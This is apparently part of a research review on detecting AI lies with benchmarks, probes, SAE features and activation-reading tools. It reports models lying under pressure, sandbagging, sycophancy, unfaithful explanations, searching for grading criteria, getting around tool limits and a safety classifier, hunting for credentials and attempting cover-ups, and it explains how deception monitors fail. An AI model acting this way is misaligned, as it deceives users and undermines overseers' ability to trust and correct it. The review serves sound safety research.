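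Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result on 86.4%. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether it had lied, and its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. Both figures are reasonable, but neither shows that the model still held its neutral belief under pressure, which Smith and colleagues question. MASK also builds the intention to mislead into its scenarios and doesn't test for it in the response.

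Judging honesty by a single proposition also causes errors. In one example, a model acting as a church's assistant knew there were rodents in the building, and a visitor asked whether the staff knew. The model said they did, but then invented a pest control company and claimed that the problem was confined to areas away from the sanctuary. MASK counted this as honest because the staff did know.

Liars' Bench covers more kinds of lie, varying both the subject of the lie (the world or the model itself) and the reason the model tells it (a prompt or its training). The main result is that a detector that works on one kind of lie often fails on another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that both families of detector it tested performed close to chance in many settings. One family consisted of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The other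 asked the model unrelated follow-up questions and looked for a pattern in the answers.

Incorrect labels may be part of the problem. In one Liars' Bench setting, a model answers a dangerous biology question correctly when the context is harmless, and wrongly when the user mentions a weapon. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key. It disagreed with the key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If all of these labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. The actual effect is probably smaller, since a mistake in the key doesn't always reverse the label.

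Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. They found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 of their own and looked for evidence of such beliefs in the chain of thought and in behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. One model told a female user that it didn't know her gender, but used the feminine form of the verb when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French for her. This is better evidence of what the model believed than a contradiction between two answers, because the model used the information that it denied having.

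Circularity seems hard to avoid when testing lie detectors, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. The test therefore includes only lies that some method can catch, and a detector's results on them may be weak evidence of how well it detects other lies.

### Twelve kinds of lie

The largest recent test of transfer is by Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They suspected that earlier detectors had failed because they were trained on lies that the model hadn't written itself. So they got open-weight models from eight families to produce their own lies in 12 settings, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples. The settings included:

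- factual lies and role-play scenarios taken from MASK;
- sycophancy, where the model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user;
- sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as when a chess model learns that it will be shut down if its rating goes above 1,200;
- unfaithful explanations, where the model picks a wrong answer because a star marks it, then justifies the choice without mentioning the star.

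As in MASK, the researchers first asked each question neutrally to record the model's belief, then asked it again under pressure. Where the answers conflicted, GPT-5 judged the case with full access to the correct answer and other background. This changed about 25% of the labels. In one setting, which tested whether a model judges a text differently if it appears to be the model's own, 46% of the labels were unstable. Many of the supposed lies about agreement were probably random changes in the answer.

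Even the revised labels are uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with a human on 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the category, but the human checked no more than ten cases in each. GPT-5 was also instructed not to infer intent, so the labels can't distinguish planned lies from automatic ones.

Hopkins and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the same measure as the AUC used for scoring explanations, applied here to lies:

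$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{lie}} > s_{\text{honest}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{lie}} = s_{\text{honest}}),$$

where $s_{\text{lie}}$ and $s_{\text{honest}}$ are the detector's scores for a randomly chosen lie and a randomly chosen honest answer. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The lie has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that honest answers tend to get the higher scores. AUROC measures only the ranking. If the detector raised an alarm only above 0.95, it would miss all three lies and still have an AUROC of 0.83.

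In one experiment, models from the Gemma 3 family were fine-tuned to answer whether they had lied, using half of the kinds of lie for training and both halves for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the familiar kinds but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the new ones, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Neither more training nor a more varied mixture of lies closed the gap.

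How well a detector transferred from one kind of lie to another seemed to depend on their surface similarity. A detector trained on models that denied being able to handle ASCII text also worked on the chess setting, where the model again pretends to be less able than it is (sandbagging). Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play, and those trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging.

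A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning. This doesn't show that the model drew on its own beliefs. Models did better when asked whether another AI had lied, which suggests that reading the transcript mattered more than introspection. The labels also came from a large model that had read the transcripts.

EleutherAI has shown that one model can detect another's lies without any evidence of what the other believes. It collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always answered incorrectly, and paired every question with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three judge models separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They could do this because language models tend to answer the same questions correctly, so a judge that can answer a question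 can guess that Gemma can too.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest three reasons fine-tuning failed to transfer. The model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, in which case the explanation that omits the star is a sincere guess. Some of the lies may be reflexes, so a detector trained on sycophancy would learn to spot agreement. And a role may change what the model believes, so a detector would learn to spot the change of context. They didn't test these possibilities or try detectors that read activations.

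### What this means for a feature labelled "deception"

A feature could pass a test of the label "deception" for any of the same reasons. In a dataset of sycophantic lies, for example, the model lies by agreeing with a user who is wrong. A feature that was active whenever the model agreed with anyone would separate these lies from honest disagreement almost perfectly, and its excerpts would be full of false statements. An explainer might therefore label it "deception", and a high AUROC would appear to confirm the label. The table lists some similar cases, each with a comparison that could reveal the error.

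| What the feature tracks | Where it could pass as "deception" | A comparison that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Sycophantic lies | The model agrees with a user who is right |
| Denial | Sandbagging, or hidden knowledge | The model truthfully says it can't do something |
| Role-play | Lies told in character | An honest character in an obvious fiction |
| Disobedience | Lies that break an instruction to be honest | A true answer that breaks an instruction |

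Research on probes suggests that this concern is realistic. A linear probe, like an SAE feature, reads one direction in the space of activations. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception on datasets where truth conflicts with some other property. In one dataset, the model is told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false one, "[11]", follows it. Every probe failed at least one of three such tests, and many tracked obedience or how likely the response was.

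*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related problem with probes trained only on examples where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. Such a probe can't distinguish the true answer from the expected one. If it has learned to track the expected answer, it does worse than chance when the task calls for giving a rival a false answer. EleutherAI found that all five of its linear probes ranked lies below honest answers on at least one dataset. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) warn that deception probes may also respond to villainous characters, high-stakes vocabulary or negative sentiment. They ran two published probes on honest text to measure false alarms.

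Some probes are useful. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detected sabotage effectively and caught deception that models had not put into words. The probe that Cooney and colleagues compared most directly with earlier work had a median AUROC of 0.91 on prompted lies and 0.75 on lies from their trained models. But its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, so the threshold that had worked for prompted lies was barely better than chance on the others. A feature could have the same problem if its label came from excerpts that activated it strongly.

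Testing a feature on many kinds of lie, with honest comparisons like those in the table, would rule out many wrong labels. But a feature that failed such a test might still be part of how the model deceives. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program can often play discovered attacks, a standard tactic, without representing them, because it finds each one through a general search for good moves. Deception in a language model could also come from a more general process, or different kinds of deception could have separate mechanisms. If the mechanisms are separate, there might be one feature for false reassurance about a product and another for feigned inability, each with its own accurate label, and no feature that "deception" correctly describes.

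## Tests of features labelled as deception

### Lying and secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet

The first features with labels about deception in a large chat model came from Claude 3 Sonnet, in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues published a list of these features, with most of the labels written by Claude. The labels include "Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others" and "Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath". Another, "People pretending to do things or lying about what they have done", sounds like a good match for an assistant that falsely reports that its tests passed.

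The researchers used labels to find such features, but they also gave the model several prompts about a concept, such as AIs pretending to be good. They kept the features that were active on all of these prompts and often discarded those that were also active on contrasting prompts.

They then steered with some of the features. If $x$ is the activation at a token, $f_i(x)$ the current value of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction, setting the feature to a chosen value $c$ gives

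$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i.$$

Templeton and colleagues held a feature for secrecy or discreetness at five times its highest recorded value at every token. If that maximum were 8, this would add 40 times the feature's direction to the model's activations at a token where the feature was otherwise inactive. In its scratchpad, Claude then planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. The feature could evidently influence whether the model planned to deceive someone, not just whether it wrote about secrets.

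In their second example, the researchers steered Claude towards an accurate answer instead. When a user asks Claude to forget a word, it normally claims to have done so, although a language model can't erase something from the text it is reading. The researchers found a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas among those active just before this answer. Holding it at twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

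Neither of those features had a label about deception. The researchers found the one for internal conflicts by working back from a false answer, a method that needs no label. It is also unclear whether the original answer was a lie, since Claude may not have known that it couldn't forget.

Templeton and colleagues cautioned that their work didn't show any feature to be useful for safety, and wrote that the more interesting question was when these features are active. Their data revealed little about when the features are active in an assistant's conversations, because neither the text used to train the SAEs nor the excerpts contained chats in the format that Claude uses. The excerpts include people talking about deception, such as complaints about websites that add advertising once they dominate their market (for a feature named "treacherous turns") and film dialogue about revenge (for "biding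 time").

In the steering experiments, the researchers usually had to push a feature outside its recorded range to get an interesting effect, so the secrecy experiment doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary strength.

### The Secret Agenda game

In September 2025, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues reported a more direct test in *The Secret Agenda*. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden minority tries to get its leader elected. The model plays that leader. Its prompt orders it to play ruthlessly to win and contains a prewritten transcript of five finished rounds. In the sixth round the model is a candidate, and two other players demand to know its party. It will probably lose if it tells the truth, but might win if it lies. A law forbids lying in speeches, but the prompt explains that nobody can check and that the new president can pardon offenders.

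All 38 models lied at least once. Grok 3 lied least often, in two of ten trials. Replacing the political parties with snails and slugs made no obvious difference, and all six models that played this version also lied at least once. Some of the reasoning mentioned lying explicitly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, noted that it could lie because the system couldn't verify its claim. Such reasoning is stronger evidence of intent than most datasets of lies contain.

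The behavioural result of "38 out of 38" is still weaker than it sounds, because DeLeeuw and colleagues ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, and a model that lies 20% of the time has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials. The models were also instructed to win ruthlessly, so the game provides little evidence about whether they lie without such pressure, as the researchers acknowledge. But testing features only requires that the model lies often and that everyone can see when it does.

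#### Which features were active

DeLeeuw and colleagues used an SAE from Gemma Scope with about 16,000 features and searched the feature labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". They then checked whether the matching features were active in transcripts where the model lied.

| Label | Activity during the lies |
|---|---|
| Deception and betrayal | Inactive in most examples |
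| Falsehoods in political speech | Inactive in most examples |
| Deception and manipulation | Inactive in most examples |
| Misinformation in news contexts | Inactive in most examples |
| Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

The same four features were mostly inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader who hid from its managers that it had used inside information. This was a different kind of test, because Gemma was processing GPT-4's lies rather than generating its own.

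The table is hard to interpret because it gives no rates. "Most examples" could mean 51% or 99%. An appendix also lists two of the silent features among those that were "consistently flagged", though this may refer to the label search. DeLeeuw and colleagues give no figures for honest play, which matters most for the secrecy feature. An honest player also knows that everyone has a secret role, so the feature might be just as active when such a player truthfully says "I am a Snail".

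How to interpret the result also depends on which part of the transcript the researchers checked, which they don't specify. The full prompt describes a game of deception and spells out the law against lying, so an accurately labelled feature for text about deception should be active on those passages. If the four features were inactive there too, their labels are poor even as descriptions of a topic. If they were inactive only on the model's answer, "I am a Liberal", the labels could still be accurate, because that sentence doesn't mention deception.

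Two of the four labels were also unlikely to fit a claim about one's role in a board game. One referred to misinformation in the news, and the other, "falsehoods in political speech", could easily mean speeches by real politicians.

#### Steering over 100 features

The steering tests used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and an SAE from the company Goodfire. DeLeeuw and colleagues chose over 100 features by hand, with labels about deception, scheming, identity and similar concepts. Goodfire's tool lets a user set each feature between −1, which the researchers describe as complete suppression, and +1, the maximum. The model, playing the leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail, even when the researchers set a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either extreme. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

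There were three exceptions, which appear only in the appendix:

- Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but it also made the output much less coherent.
- Raising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" to the maximum made the model confess, in the style of a public apology.
- Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" to the maximum made the model lie in response to prompts where it was otherwise honest.

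The last of these is a small success for labels, since a feature with a label about deception did cause lying. A reader could not have predicted the confession from the feature's label. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that steering some features may have broken the game because lying and coherent play depend on the same features. If so, steering might have removed the lie in a few of the incoherent outputs, along with much else.

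The steering failures are less informative than they look. In the steering formula, suppressing an inactive feature means setting $c = 0$ when $f_i(x)$ is already 0, so $x' = x$, though Goodfire's tool may not work exactly this way. If the deception features in Llama were as inactive as those in Gemma, turning them down could not have stopped a lie, and the steering result would add nothing to the finding about activity. Turning the features up couldn't reveal much either, because the model was already lying nearly every time.

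Turning down a feature for bananas to stop a model from mentioning them is not a fair comparison with turning down "tactical deception" to stop it from lying. Removing a topic from a text is easier than changing whether a statement is true. The equivalent test would be whether turning down "tactical deception" stops the model from discussing deception, and it might well do so.

### The insider-trading test

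DeLeeuw and colleagues got more encouraging results when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 variations of the stock-trader scenario, gave them to Llama 70B, and sorted the responses into those that made the illegal trade, those that identified the trade without making it, and everything else, which they counted as refusals. For each feature they calculated

$$|\,\text{mean activation on trades} - \text{mean activation on refusals}\,|$$

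and ranked the features by this difference. Plots of the activations showed the two groups in separate clusters, both with an SAE for the 70B model and with one for the much smaller Llama 8B.

One study concludes that unlabelled activations can separate deceptive from compliant responses. However, none of the top features it lists seems to be about deception. Their labels are "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order has to state a quantity, while a refusal doesn't, so the features could separate the two groups just because the texts contain different words. The prompts also differed between the groups, so the features might reflect wording that made a trade more likely.

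Making an illegal trade is also different from lying about it. In the original experiment, the deception came after the trade, when GPT-4 reported to its manager. Comparing honest and dishonest reports after the same trade would have tested for deception.

The ranking also has a statistical problem. Each SAE has about 65,000 features, and the researchers chose the ones that differed most on the same 149 prompts they used to display the separation. If one feature in a thousand looked different by chance, that would be about 65 features. Testing the chosen features on new prompts would show which differences were real.

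*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports a similar search with a cleaner contrast. It compares a model's activations under instructions to answer truthfully and instructions to deceive, and picks the two features in each layer that differ most. Some were almost binary, such as one in layer 16 that was active almost exclusively under truthful instructions and one in layer 32 that showed the reverse pattern. A search by contrast can therefore find features that separate the two conditions without using labels. But because the instructions also differ between the conditions, a feature that was active whenever the prompt asked for something false would give the same result, even if it played no part in producing the lie.

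### Four explanations for silence

If a feature labelled "deception" stays inactive while a model lies, there are at least four possible reasons.

| Explanation | What experiments should find |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong | The feature is often inactive even on new text that is plainly about deception |
| The label is right, but for text about deception | The feature is active on stories about liars and inactive when the model lies about something else |
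| The SAE has no feature for deceiving | A probe on the model's raw activations recognises new kinds of lie, but no feature does |
| The model has no single direction for deceiving | A probe trained on one kind of lie fails on other kinds, although each kind can be recognised separately |

These cases can occur together. A model may have a direction for deceiving that the SAE missed, while the SAE's feature for stories about deception is labelled accurately. In another version of the wrong-label case, the right feature may exist under a label like "formal declarations". A search for deception labels would then never find it, and the inactive feature would be the wrong one to examine.

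With a few changes, the snail game could help to tell these explanations apart. Researchers would run it many times with the model as an honest snail and many times with the model as the leader of the slugs, and keep only the runs in which it says "I am a Snail". They would then compare the activations on those words alone, which are the same in both roles but are a lie only when the model leads the slugs.

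That isn't quite enough, because the prompts assign different roles. A feature that meant "I am a slug" would be active in only one set. So the same leader also has to say something true, such as which player it nominated in the last round. A feature for having a secret role should be active on both of the leader's statements, while a feature for lying should be active only on the false one.

DeLeeuw and colleagues already have a version of the game, with parties called Truthers and Liars, that would help to separate talking about deception from deceiving. Qwen2.5-72B, as leader of the Truthers, falsely told the others "I am a Liar", while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as leader of the Liars, admitted being one. Both answers mention lying, but only Qwen's is a lie. If a single model gave both kinds of answer, a feature for the topic of lying should be active on both.

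Researchers would then train a probe on the matched statements and test it on lies from other settings, such as the car dealer's brakes and the software tests. They would test every SAE feature the same way, whatever its label. If some feature carries over about as well as the probe, the SAE already contains the right feature, and it needs a better label. If only the probe carries over, the SAE is at fault. If neither does, the model may have no common direction for deceiving.

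A probe's failure to detect deception doesn't by itself show that the model has no direction for it. The probe can also fail because some of the supposed lies aren't lies, which is a known problem with existing datasets. And a model could have a direction for planned deception but none for automatic deception, in which case a dataset that mixes the two would hide that direction.

### Probes trained on labelled lies

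No study has run this whole experiment, but comparisons between probes and SAE features cover parts of it. A probe has a large advantage over a labelled feature because it is trained on examples of lies. A feature with a reliable label would not need such examples, which is much of its appeal because good ones are hard to get.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) made the closest comparison for deception in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset containing three kinds of dishonest answer: fabrication, omission and exaggeration. One set of probes used the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B at layer 31 of 46 as input, and another used the 131,072 features of a Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer. They tested both sets on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench.

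The table gives AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance. The last two columns are for probes trained on half of the examples of one kind of lie and tested on the other half. The probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its answer was deceptive, so their scores are a rough guide to what is possible rather than a strict upper limit.

| Kind of lie | Raw, trained on DolusChat | SAE, trained on DolusChat | Raw, trained on this kind | SAE, trained on this kind |
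|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be something it is not, such as a human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Probes on SAE features did about as well as probes on raw activations in every row. This suggests that the SAE kept most of the information the probes could use, which is evidence against it being the main obstacle here. Both kinds of probe did poorly on unfamiliar lies and much better on the kind they were trained on, roughly as expected if different lies had different directions. Letting the probe also use products of activations raised the average on unfamiliar lies only from 0.50 to 0.56.

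The failure was worse in a second model, Mistral Small 3.1, where a simple probe scored only 0.13 or 0.14 on denials of dangerous knowledge. It nearly always ranked the lies as more honest than the truths. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the direction for a plain fabrication is reversed when a model denies dangerous knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to detect something like caution. A model that refuses to discuss a weapon sounds careful, and honest answers in DolusChat may sound careful too.

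These results have other limits. Moustafa and colleagues don't say whether Gemma 2 wrote the lies in the test sets. If it was only reading another model's lies, its activations may not have contained any deception to find. The low ceiling for wrong answers in a harmful context could also reflect labelling errors, since Cooney and colleagues disputed about a third of the supposed lies in that setting. Finally, a probe that combines up to 131,072 features doesn't show how well any one of them detects deception, and a single feature labelled "deception" would probably do worse.

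Probes can do very well in narrower tests. According to Moustafa and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that a probe separated deceptive responses from control responses almost perfectly. The probe reads the model's activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the supplied answer "No". Moustafa and colleagues trained probes of this design on DolusChat and tested them on the four kinds of lie in Liars' Bench. The probes scored between 0.41 and 0.58 with Gemma 2 27B and between 0.12 and 0.55 with Mistral Small 3.1. The method may be fine, but high scores in one setting evidently don't guarantee much in another.

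#### Google DeepMind's comparison

The best-known comparison of probes with SAE features is about harmful requests rather than deception. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect whether a user of Gemma 2 9B had harmful intent. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on others that used unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

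An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on these new prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. The best single SAE feature did not fit even the training data well. A combination of about 20 features did, but it still performed worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half of that gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUROC on unfamiliar prompts was about 0.05 lower than with the original activations, so the SAE had lost something relevant. This at least partly supports the missing-feature explanation for harmful intent, but the researchers list several other possibilities. The model might not represent harmful intent as one concept, and the probe might be combining many other concepts. Or the SAE might represent accidental patterns in the data as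 well as it represents real ones. The researchers guess that several of these are true.

Harmful intent is probably easier to detect than deception, because it is usually visible in the prompt and the model has been trained to refuse such requests. If SAE features detect harmful intent poorly, they will probably be worse at detecting lies. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes on deception too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, covers a broader range of tasks. It reports that SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't reliably improve the set's performance.

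Features did better when examples were very scarce. Templeton and colleagues chose seven concepts for which steering with a feature had worked, and built another direction for each from one or two positive and negative examples. The direction built from examples worked about as well as the feature for two concepts, but only the feature was useful for the other five, including secrecy. The comparison favours features because of how the concepts were chosen, and more examples would have helped the other directions. However, only a few examples may be available for a new form of deception.

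Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that SAE features can reveal flaws in a dataset, which is useful whether or not the features outperform probes. Only their harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that responds to question marks was among the best at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones. The team removed this and similar flaws before training the final probes. A dataset of lies could have such flaws too, and a readable feature might be a quick way to notice them.

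### Features active during real misbehaviour

The strongest recent evidence for labelled features comes from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's abilities and safety tests. In February 2026, Anthropic listed SAE features among the practical tools it had tried in assessing Claude Opus 4.6. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a much larger effort, in which Anthropic used features to monitor samples of the model's behaviour during training, on tasks where the model could really misbehave.

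The process had several steps, which also served as checks on the labels:

1. An automated system built pairs of contrasting texts for a list of concepts, including deception, and used them to identify the matching features. The researchers added others that they had noticed in earlier investigations.
2. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if this was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
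3. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The team dropped groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
4. After a further filter for worrying behaviour, people read the most concerning groups.

The third step deals with features that respond to text about deception, and confirms that they do so often enough to need a filter. Some filtering would be necessary anyway, because the threshold is set so that each feature should flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts. With 20 independent features, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged by at least one.

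Several of the remaining episodes are persuasive as individual cases. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria for grading its work, which it eventually found. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active while it used an application menu to get around the limits on its tools.

In a case more closely related to deception, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to supply it later. Features labelled as evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote this comment, though the text mentioned none of those things. An explainer's label had, in effect, predicted something about the model's conduct, which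 is the opposite of what DeLeeuw and colleagues found.

The feature activations still don't show that the model meant to deceive anyone. Anthropic also used a model that puts activations into words, and its output described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, without any sign that the model thought this was wrong. In a second, similarly ambiguous episode, the model was asked to delete some files but had no tool for doing so because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active, which would lead someone who saw only the label to expect something much worse, but the solution was valid.

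*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, describes two attempted cover-ups by early versions of the model. Features for concealment, backdoors and strategic manipulation were active during both. In one of them the model called its own trick "sneaky", so an observer had little need of the features to recognise the cover-up.

A few things could explain the difference from the Secret Agenda results. Anthropic used contrasting examples to pick features, while DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the labels for words. Anthropic's SAE was also far bigger, so it was less likely to lack the relevant features. The summary mentions a feature numbered 1,655,515, which implies at least a hundred times as many features as the Gemma Scope SAE had. Anthropic also started from transcripts in which the features were active and then looked for misbehaviour, while DeLeeuw and colleagues started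 from known lies.

Because of that last difference, these cases can't show how much deception the features miss. A transcript in which the model deceived someone without activating any of the features would never have been flagged. The examples also lack matched controls, such as a run in which the model looked through the same files for an innocent reason. Anthropic did use such controls when it studied directions for emotions and character traits, comparing destructive actions with harmless ones in similar transcripts. The same could be done for "strategic manipulation".

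In an Anthropic test reported by The Decoder, agents investigated a model with a planted flaw. Agents with SAE tools almost never found the cause, while those with natural language autoencoders found it in 12% of runs.

#### Why steering can mislead

Anthropic's steering tests also suggest a problem with the usual way of checking such labels, since raising a feature may not increase the behaviour its label describes. In one episode, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. The team raised a feature for "unsafe and risky code", expecting this to encourage the search. A moderate increase instead made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. Lowering the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model never considered it and tried ordinary methods. In some other settings, a small increase made the bad behaviour more common and a larger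 one produced refusals.

Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, so a slight increase makes the model consider the action, while a large one makes the model avoid it. If a feature for deception works the same way, which it might, setting it only to its minimum and maximum, as DeLeeuw and colleagues report doing for "tactical deception", could miss an effect at intermediate strengths. It would be better to test a range of strengths and have researchers read the outputs, because "stopped lying" could mean that the model told the truth, refused to play or became incoherent.

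A label that passes a steering test may not stay accurate. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during training, so researchers would have to repeat the test on each new version of the model.

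## Putting single activations into words

A feature's label comes from excerpts of unrelated text and stays the same wherever the feature is active. The alternative is to have a language model describe one activation from the conversation being studied, so that the description applies to a specific token in that conversation.

### Asking a model what its own features mean

The approach began as a cheap way to label features. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X", but replaced its activation at "X" with a feature's direction, multiplied by a chosen number. The model then defined the direction as if it were a word. (SAEExplainer later added training to a similar set-up.)

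The model gave contradictory definitions when the multiplier was too small, and definitions generic enough to fit anything when it was too large. The researchers therefore generated 32 explanations per feature, using different multipliers, and ranked them automatically.

They compared the results with Neuronpedia's labels, which GPT-3.5 had written from a few excerpts. They checked 100 features by hand, all ones where a judge model had found that the self-explanation and the label disagreed. Under lenient grading, only the self-explanation was right for 33 features and only the label was right for 9. Under strict grading, the counts were 20 and 21. Strict grading penalised the model for describing a meaning when the feature was active on one particular word or spelling, which it often did. For example, its explanations of a feature active on words beginning with "Char" included a gift (as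 in "charity") and something charming.

### Activation oracles

A feature's direction is the same in every conversation, so a self-explanation can't distinguish one conversation from another. Activation oracles read the activations themselves. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about activations from the original. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" If $h$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $v$ is the activation it has to read, the method replaces $h$ with

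$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

This rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, so that activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

The training data consisted of about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a hidden system prompt, answering yes/no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The third needs no human labels, so researchers can produce examples of it from any text.

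One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a second task, in which the model followed a concealed instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. Methods that prompt the model without reading its activations did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

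A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle read a secret belief or plan. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a confound called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby words from the activation and answers from those. An oracle asked whether the car dealer's assistant is lying could recover a sentence about brakes and guess from it. The question is also a cue to what the researcher suspects.

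### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic released in May 2026, need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build each one from two copies of the subject model. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only these passages and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

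$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big],$$

where $h$ is the activation, rescaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbaliser's text and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\big[\|h-\bar h\|^2\big]},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose that always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

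Untrained copies don't work because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm-up stage. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's description from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the description. After this stage, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

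In the main stage, the reconstructor keeps learning directly from its errors, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several texts about the same activation. If three texts lead to reconstruction errors of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.25, training makes the second more likely. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

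The loss doesn't require readable text, so the two models could in principle develop a code. In some early runs without the warm-up, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. The warm-up starts the verbaliser in a readable style, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from that style. To look for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the finished texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the useful information was in the text's ordinary meaning. The writing still got worse during training.

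### What one activation carries

In the dealer's conversation, a short excerpt around "good order" leaves out the inspection report. But the subject model has processed the report, so its activation at "good order" may contain information about it. The verbaliser's output could then include the failed inspection without the verbaliser being given any of the conversation's text.

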